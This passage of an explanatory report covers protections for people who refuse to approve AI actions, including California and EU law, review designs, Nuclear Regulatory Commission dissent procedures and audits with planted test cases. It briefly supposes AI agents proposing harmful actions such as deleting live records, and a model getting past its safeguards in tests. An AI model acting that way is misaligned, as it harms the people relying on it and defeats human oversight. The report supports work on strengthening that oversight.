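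Neither Sheppard nor Holland & Knight describes any ban on punishing clinicians who use their own judgment to override AI. Licensing boards enforce the law through their powers over professional misconduct and unlicensed practice. A nurse could argue that a hospital that punishes overrides has failed to take reasonable steps, but even if the board agreed, it would not normally restore her performance rating or her raise. Nonalgorithmic likewise concludes that California strengthened the rule that judgment stays with the clinician but did not enact the proposed protections for clinicians who disagree with an algorithm.

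AB 1979 may still help some clinicians indirectly. An older California law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, bars employers from punishing employees who refuse to take part in something illegal. If a hospital let an AI system make a decision that only a nurse may make, a nurse who refused to go along could argue she was refusing to break AB 1979. This rule would be harder to apply to Hart's case, because giving fluids on a charge nurse's instruction was probably legal, even though Hart thought it was dangerous.

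Another new law, SB 947, covers software that evaluates employees. From July 2027, employers in California may not discipline or dismiss someone based on such software alone, and must have a person corroborate the decision with other evidence. If a program flagged the nurse in the example as slow, the hospital could not suspend her for that alone. But her supervisor's own review could count as the other evidence, and her override may have annoyed that supervisor.

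Unions won seven of the nine AI bills they pushed for, according to *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026). The two they lost were meant to protect health workers.

### Whistleblower laws for AI staff

A separate group of laws, mainly about reporting danger, now protects safety staff at AI companies. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents at companies that develop the most advanced models. The company may not punish them for telling certain people, including the state's attorney general, federal authorities and their own superiors, about a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk.

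SB 53 does not mention refusing to approve a release, but a safety lead may get some protection if she gives reasons. Writing only "not approved" discloses nothing, whereas telling her boss that the model got past its safeguards in three tests out of ten passes on information about a possible danger. If the company then moved her to another job, it could claim that it did so because she withheld approval, not because of what she told her boss. That claim would be hard to defend because SB 53, like the Senate bill, uses the contributing-reason test. California therefore gives AI staff who report catastrophic dangers an easier test to meet than AB 2575 would have given nurses.

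However, the danger must meet SB 53's definition of a catastrophic risk, which is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Losing $2 million worth of customer records would fall far short of the damage threshold. The law also leaves independent evaluators such as METR off its list of recipients for protected reports. The dispute over the three researchers dismissed in October 2026 centres on OpenAI staff's contacts with METR. The researchers' warnings to their own managers would be easier to bring under the law than conversations with METR.

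The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would cover more employers and less severe dangers. It would protect people who report a security vulnerability, a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. An employee could therefore report something legal but dangerous. Someone who suffered retaliation could get their job back, with double back pay. Like SB 53, the bill focuses on providing information, so it would protect the explanation for a refusal more clearly than the refusal itself. It has the same January 2027 deadline as the Right to Override Act.

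The EU's AI Act applies the 2019 Whistleblower Directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The directive bans many kinds of retaliation, including negative performance assessments and withheld promotions. It also makes retaliation easier to prove than the American laws do. Once an employee shows that she made a report and then suffered harm, the court presumes the report was the reason, and the employer has to prove otherwise.

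This presumption would solve much of the nurse's problem with her rating, but only if she had reported a breach, and overriding an alert is not a report. An overseer whose employer punishes her overrides could report that the employer has denied her the authority that Article 26 requires. The directive would then protect her from punishment for the report, but not from the earlier punishment for the override. She also can't report a breach of Article 26 until the article applies to her employer's system, in December 2027 at the earliest.

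## Which measures help a refusal right to hold?

An employer can make refusals easier and safer without waiting for a law. The most useful measure depends on where the organisation currently loses objections.

### Where objections get lost

Suppose a company's AI agents propose 100 harmful actions in a year. Approvers recognise 80% of them as harmful, object to half of those, and stop the action in 70% of the cases where they object. They then stop 28 of the 100 actions, miss 20, say nothing about 40, and object to 12 without stopping them.

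| What the company improves | Recognised | Voiced | Stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80 | 40 | 28 |
| Approvers recognise every harmful action | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Approvers voice every objection | 80 | 80 | 56 |
| Every voiced objection stops the action | 80 | 40 | 40 |

With these invented figures, perfect training in spotting errors would stop only seven more harmful actions, while getting everyone to speak up would double the number stopped. Training would help more in a hospital whose nurses speak freely but miss most bad alerts. The table also slightly overstates the benefit of speaking up, because the objections people now keep to themselves may be the ones they are least sure of, and managers might reject more of those.

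Penalties for refusing don't change how many harmful actions the company stops this year, but they can lower the number next year. If colleagues see an engineer lose a raise after refusing, and then voice only 40% of their objections instead of 50%, the company will stop 22 harmful actions instead of 28.

### Helping approvers form an objection

An approver can record a judgement before seeing the AI's output. A nurse might note what treatment she thinks a patient needs before seeing the alert's recommendation. A biased model could still mislead her, as happened to clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment, but her note would leave a record of the disagreement that someone could follow up.

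Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested measures of this kind in an experiment published in 2021. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's advice, and others had to wait for it. These measures reduced reliance on wrong advice more than simple explanations did, but participants disliked the designs that worked best. A company that adopts such designs should therefore expect employees to complain and try to get around them.

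Kasneci and Kasneci recommend steps like these for actions with serious consequences, along with a text field where approvers justify the decision in their own words. An approver who has to write why a deletion is safe may notice that she doesn't know, but she could also ask an AI to write the justification.

Before an engineer opens the agent's summary of an AI-written database change, she can list what would make any such change safe, such as a tested backup. The company can also hide her colleagues' votes until she has entered her own, which prevents reviewers from following earlier votes instead of their own judgment.

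A minimum review time protects her from the 5 p.m. deadline. If the system won't accept an approval for twenty minutes, her manager can't blame her for taking that long. But the minimum has to fit the workload. The lender's reviewer who checks 300 proposals a day would need 25 hours to spend five minutes on each. A timer also can't make anyone read the proposal. A reviewer with too much to do may open it and answer email until the time is up.

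The lender could instead send its reviewers fewer proposals. Kasneci and Kasneci suggest automating low-risk actions, asking a person to confirm medium-risk ones with the evidence displayed, and requiring independent verification of high-risk ones. This gives reviewers more time for riskier actions, but someone has to sort the actions by risk, and no approver will see one that the lender wrongly classifies as low-risk.

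Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, asked people with backgrounds in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the kinds of error the AI was prone to, or about making sure borderline cases were graded fairly. They also wanted a clearer idea of their responsibilities and a chance to talk to other overseers. These are impressions from four workshops, and an approach people prefer may not catch more errors.

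### Helping approvers voice it

A second approver from outside the reporting line gives the engineer a possible ally, and having an ally greatly reduced conformity in Asch's experiments. The second approver also doesn't depend on the engineer's manager for a raise. If each approver would notice and object to 40% of harmful changes, and they work independently, at least one will object to 64%. If both read the same AI summary and miss the same problems, the figure could stay at 40%. It could fall below that if each checks less carefully because the other is checking too.

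Checkable records let the engineer verify the manager's claim that two colleagues have already agreed. She could find that one colleague ran the tests and the other read only the summary, and then judge how far to rely on each approval. Kasneci and Kasneci want such a record for every action an AI carries out, including the evidence it used, how uncertain it was, and which policy rule authorised the action.

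These records can put the employees in them at risk, because a manager could count them to see who refuses most often. The federal Right to Override Act would restrict the sharing of individual override records for this reason. A company can reduce the risk by attaching the record to the change, where the next approver needs it, and not producing totals for each employee.

Aviation and medicine use two-challenge rules, which tell people what to do when a colleague ignores a concern. In the cockpit, a pilot who gets no adequate response after two challenges takes over the controls. The US government's TeamSTEPPS programme teaches health workers who see a danger to raise it at least twice and then go to a supervisor or someone higher up. The engineer might first ask whether anyone has tested the backup, then say that she can't approve a permanent deletion until someone does, and then call a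 designated person outside her team.

The rule makes repeating an objection an ordinary step, so it looks less like defiance. But the person objecting also needs a next step if they are ignored, such as taking control or appealing to someone else. A co-pilot can take over flying the aircraft, but a nurse usually can't take over an operation from a surgeon. Boisjoly and Thompson tried more than once to persuade Thiokol's managers that launching Challenger was dangerous, and then had nobody else to turn to inside the company.

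Training can get people to use such rules, at least in simulations. May Pian-Smith and colleagues reported in 2009 that after a session on the two-challenge rule, anaesthesia trainees challenged senior doctors more effectively in a simulated operation. But in the breathing-tube simulation, many students never challenged the doctor, even though they had recently practised speaking up.

The effect of assertiveness training on accidents is more doubtful. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which the training made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises, but also reviews of crew resource management, the wider teamwork training that airlines introduced and other industries copied, which did not find that it improved safety. They conclude that individual assertiveness isn't enough, because the listener, the group and the organisation's policies matter too. The lack of a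 measured effect doesn't prove that the training is useless, since an airline with one serious accident every ten years would need decades to see whether a course had halved its risk.

### Making a refusal stop the action

A refusal is easier to accept when the work can go elsewhere, as with the water utility's crews. Toyota's line-stop cord makes this routine. A worker who sees a problem on the assembly line pulls the cord, which sets off a light and a sound to call a team leader. The line keeps moving while the worker and leader look at the problem. If they solve it before the car reaches the end of the work station, the leader cancels the alarm; otherwise, the line stops.

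A pull therefore begins as a request for help and usually causes little disruption. The worker doesn't have to prove that the problem justifies stopping the factory, because the line will stop unless somebody deals with it. Thiokol's engineers, by contrast, had to show that the launch would fail.

A software company could copy this by giving engineers a button that calls a database specialist. The AI agent could keep working on a copy of the database in the meantime, but would have to stop before deleting live records. This would work only if the specialist came quickly. If help took two hours, engineers would soon learn that pressing the button makes them work late and annoys their manager.

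Toyota's reputation for quality is not good evidence about the cord alone, because the company also gave its workers team leaders with time to respond and managers who expected them to pull it. Workers might not use the same cord in a factory where managers shouted at them for pulling it.

Some refusals will still lead to disagreement. A company can require that only a named senior person may overrule a refusal, and only in writing, so that a manager can't simply ask a third colleague to approve the action. The senior person then answers for the deletion and so has a reason to have the backup tested.

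*Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), a review of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's dissent procedures, describes a similar rule at the Food and Drug Administration. A decision-maker there who goes against the recommendation on a disagreement must explain why in a memo.

A signature alone is not enough. NASA could not tell from Kilminster's that Thiokol's engineers still objected. The written decision should therefore include the approver's objection in her own words and go to everyone who relies on the approval. The rule will also achieve little if the senior person has the same delivery target as the manager, or overrules so many refusals that the explanations become boilerplate.

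### Protecting the approver afterwards

A company can start by removing approvals per month and similar counts from approvers' ratings. It could instead rate them on how well they review, for example by how many planted errors they catch. This removes only the automatic penalty for refusing, because a manager may still remember who held up a release.

A personnel officer outside the team could also check, a year or so later, how people who refused have fared. The ten engineers in the earlier example are too few for statistics, but a large company could combine data from all its teams. If refusing raised the chance of a poor rating from 20% to 35%, the company would need roughly 140 people who had refused and 140 comparable colleagues to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. A smaller company could have a second manager review every poor rating given to someone who refused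 in the past year. That manager should read the person's work before seeing the rating.

Comparisons like these can miss people who leave. If the engineers who suffer most resign before their next review, the ones who remain will look well treated, so the personnel officer also has to count departures.

A union or professional body can give the approver an advocate who doesn't work for her manager. In Hilgert's cases, workers with a union contract did best. But Pugliese's union fought for him only after the press embarrassed it. A professional body could also publish a minimum standard, such as a tested backup before any permanent deletion, which the engineer could cite as the gas workers cited their procedures.

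### How the nuclear regulator handles dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants, combines many of these measures in two procedures for its own staff. Employees use the non-concurrence process when they won't sign off on a draft document. They use the differing professional opinion programme to challenge a position the agency has already adopted.

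Non-concurrence is the closer match to refusing sign-off. Under the NRC (2020) directive, employees write their reasons on a form that accompanies the document. Everyone else who must agree to the document has to read the form, and so does the person who signs. If the document goes to the agency's commissioners, the form goes with it. Managers must adjust schedules "to the extent possible" and must not hold the objector accountable for the delay.

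These rules don't give employees a veto. The signer can read the objection and sign anyway, and the directive allows signing before the case closes. The manager who decides the case is normally directly above the signer in the same part of the organisation, and so may share the signer's reasons for wanting the document issued.

The programme for differing professional opinions is more independent but much slower. In its directive, NRC (2023) describes these steps:

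1. The employee explains the disagreement in writing, says what could happen if the agency ignores it, proposes alternatives and may suggest people to review it.
2. A panel, normally of three, investigates. One member comes from the employee's list, and the chair normally comes from an office other than the one responsible for the disputed position.
3. The panel agrees with the employee on a summary of the issues, then writes a report. It may not consider the employee's possible motives.
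4. A senior manager decides and gives reasons in writing. The panel's advice is not binding.
5. The employee may appeal to the agency's top executive or, for some offices, to the commissioners.

The NRC aims to finish the first four steps in 135 working days, or about six months, and an appeal in another 77. Meanwhile the disputed position usually stays in effect, and the employee must still carry out work that follows from the final decision. This procedure can correct a policy on approving AI actions, but it is too slow to help an engineer who has to decide the same day whether to approve one. For simpler disputes, the NRC tries to reach an agreement within ten working days of screening the complaint.

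Including one person from the employee's list on a review panel doesn't stop managers from choosing the majority. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* describes a dispute over whether the Palo Verde nuclear plant could keep running for weeks with an emergency diesel generator out of service. The panel included a candidate the employee had proposed, but managers chose the other three members, and most of the panel sided with management. The majority may have been right, but an employee who expected this outcome would have had little reason to start the process. Each side could instead choose one member, and those two could choose a third, as in many arbitrations.

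The directive also bans reprisals by managers and colleagues. Using the programme may not count against anyone in appraisals, and employees may prepare their case during working hours. An employee who wants to stay hidden can ask a manager to submit the opinion for them. That option doesn't exist for non-concurrence, because the person's agreement is visibly missing.

### What NRC staff thought of the protection

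Many staff remained wary. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, published results from an internal NRC study he had obtained. In a 2015 survey, 68% of employees said they could raise any concern without fear of retaliation, and 77% said it was safe to speak up. In the previous year, 20% had heard of someone who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Many of them could have heard about the same person, so this doesn't mean that one in five objectors suffered.

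Lochbaum worked for the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that has long criticised the agency. The group's report, *The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and Safety Culture*, says that only 15% of staff would be willing to raise a safety concern through the differing professional opinion programme, and that 53% thought their co-workers would not use non-concurrence. Some of this reluctance is probably fear, but a process that takes six months would put people off even if nobody punished them.

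Surveys of people who had used the programme are almost useless because so few people had used it. Staff filed fewer than a dozen differing professional opinions a year. Lochbaum calculated from the percentages that nine people had answered in 2013. In 2016 every result was 0% or 100%, so there may have been only one respondent, who reported negative consequences. The internal study found what appeared to be five reports of reprisal across the agency in three years.

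Believing that dissent is dangerous can silence people even if the belief is wrong, as an agency report quoted in Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) acknowledged. At a congressional hearing that week, Senator Markey, who later introduced the Right to Override Act, said a growing number of NRC whistleblowers had contacted his staff.

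The NRC has since changed its procedures. In a 2019 plan, officials promised to consider new ways for staff to report retaliation for raising safety concerns, and the 2023 directive refers to a policy for handling such reports. The 2015 survey predates these changes, so it can't show whether they worked. It found that about a third of staff didn't feel free to raise every concern they had, even with written protection, a formal procedure and a union.

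### How to find out whether refusals survive

The number of refusals is a poor measure of whether a refusal right holds. Suppose two companies each review 1,000 AI changes and refuse 10, all of them harmful. Both have a refusal rate of 1%, even if one refused every harmful change and the other approved 90 more. Harrison likewise concluded that the number of formal disagreements at the NRC could rise or fall for good or bad reasons. He found that NASA, the Federal Aviation Administration and the Food and Drug Administration had only staff surveys to measure how well their own dissent procedures worked.

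An audit of approvals can tell the two companies apart. If specialists thoroughly check a random sample of 100 of the 990 approved changes, they should find about nine harmful ones at the second company and none at the first. But audits work badly when harm is rare. If only one approved change in 1,000 is harmful, a sample of 100 will contain no harmful changes about 90% of the time.

Planted test cases work better for rare dangers, because the company knows which changes are harmful. At airports, software already adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of real bags and records whether the screener notices. A software company could plant harmful changes among real ones, as long as its system blocked any that the reviewers approved.

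Planted cases also give reviewers a reason to keep reading. The reviewer in the earlier example, who needed ten minutes per change, found a fault only about once a month. If the company plants a test in one of every 50 changes, she should see one roughly every working day. The tests have to resemble real mistakes, or she may get better at recognising tests than danger. Scores from only a few tests are also misleading. A reviewer who catches 16 of 20 planted mistakes scores 80%, but her true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

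A company can use the same cases to measure pressure. After earlier reviewers approve a planted change, the company could show their approvals to a random half of the next reviewers and hide them from the rest. If 60 of 100 reviewers refuse the change without seeing the approvals, but only 45 of 100 refuse after seeing them, the approvals probably make reviewers less likely to refuse. If the approvals had no effect, a gap at least that large would arise about one time in thirty. The company wouldn't have to invent a deadline or lie about who had agreed, but it should tell staff beforehand that it runs such tests.

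Confidential interviews with reviewers who approved the planted changes can help show whether they noticed a problem and kept quiet or missed it. The company can then track each real refusal to see whether the action stopped and, if it went ahead, whether anyone produced new evidence first and who approved it. Together with the later checks on pay and promotion, these steps would cover all four tests of whether the refusal right survives.

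### Does protection invite obstruction?

Employers fear that staff who can't be punished for refusing will refuse too often. Some might use a safety objection to delay a project they dislike, or to avoid responsibility for anything risky. Evidence that people often use poor judgment when they overrule AI makes this a serious concern.

A good-faith condition can exclude some of these refusals without requiring proof of danger. It could require the engineer to say what worries her and what would settle it, such as a backup test. Somebody who refuses honestly can usually answer in two sentences, while somebody who wants to block the project may keep changing the answer, which a reviewer can see from the record. The NRC won't reopen an issue it has already considered through the programme unless there is significant new information. This prevents people from repeating the same objection but lets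 them return with better evidence.

Senior NRC managers agreed that the agency shouldn't make it harder to start a disagreement. Harrison reports that they wanted to match the effort spent on each case to its importance. For AI approvals, a specialist might settle most refusals in fifteen minutes and send only the hard ones to a senior manager. This takes less effort than a full inquiry, and the approver doesn't need to know beforehand which of her doubts will prove serious.

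Planted test cases can help here too, if some of them are harmless. Suppose two engineers each refuse nine out of ten harmful test changes, but one refuses 5 of 100 harmless ones and the other refuses 60. The second engineer needs training or different work, and her manager can tell her so without punishing her for any real refusal.

While a refusal is under review, the action should stay on hold, but the senior person should have to decide by a fixed time, and the case should move up a level if they don't. If the action went ahead automatically after a day, a manager could get past the refusal by waiting. Letting the senior person decide also keeps the engineer from having a permanent veto. A patient with suspected sepsis can't wait for this kind of review, so a hospital needs a second clinician at the bedside within minutes.

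Delays will still cost money. Suppose protection leads a company's engineers to refuse 100 more changes a year, and quick checks keep the cost of each delay to $5,000. The extra refusals cost $500,000 a year, so they break even if they prevent one $2 million loss every four years. If each delay cost $20,000, they would have to prevent one such loss every year.
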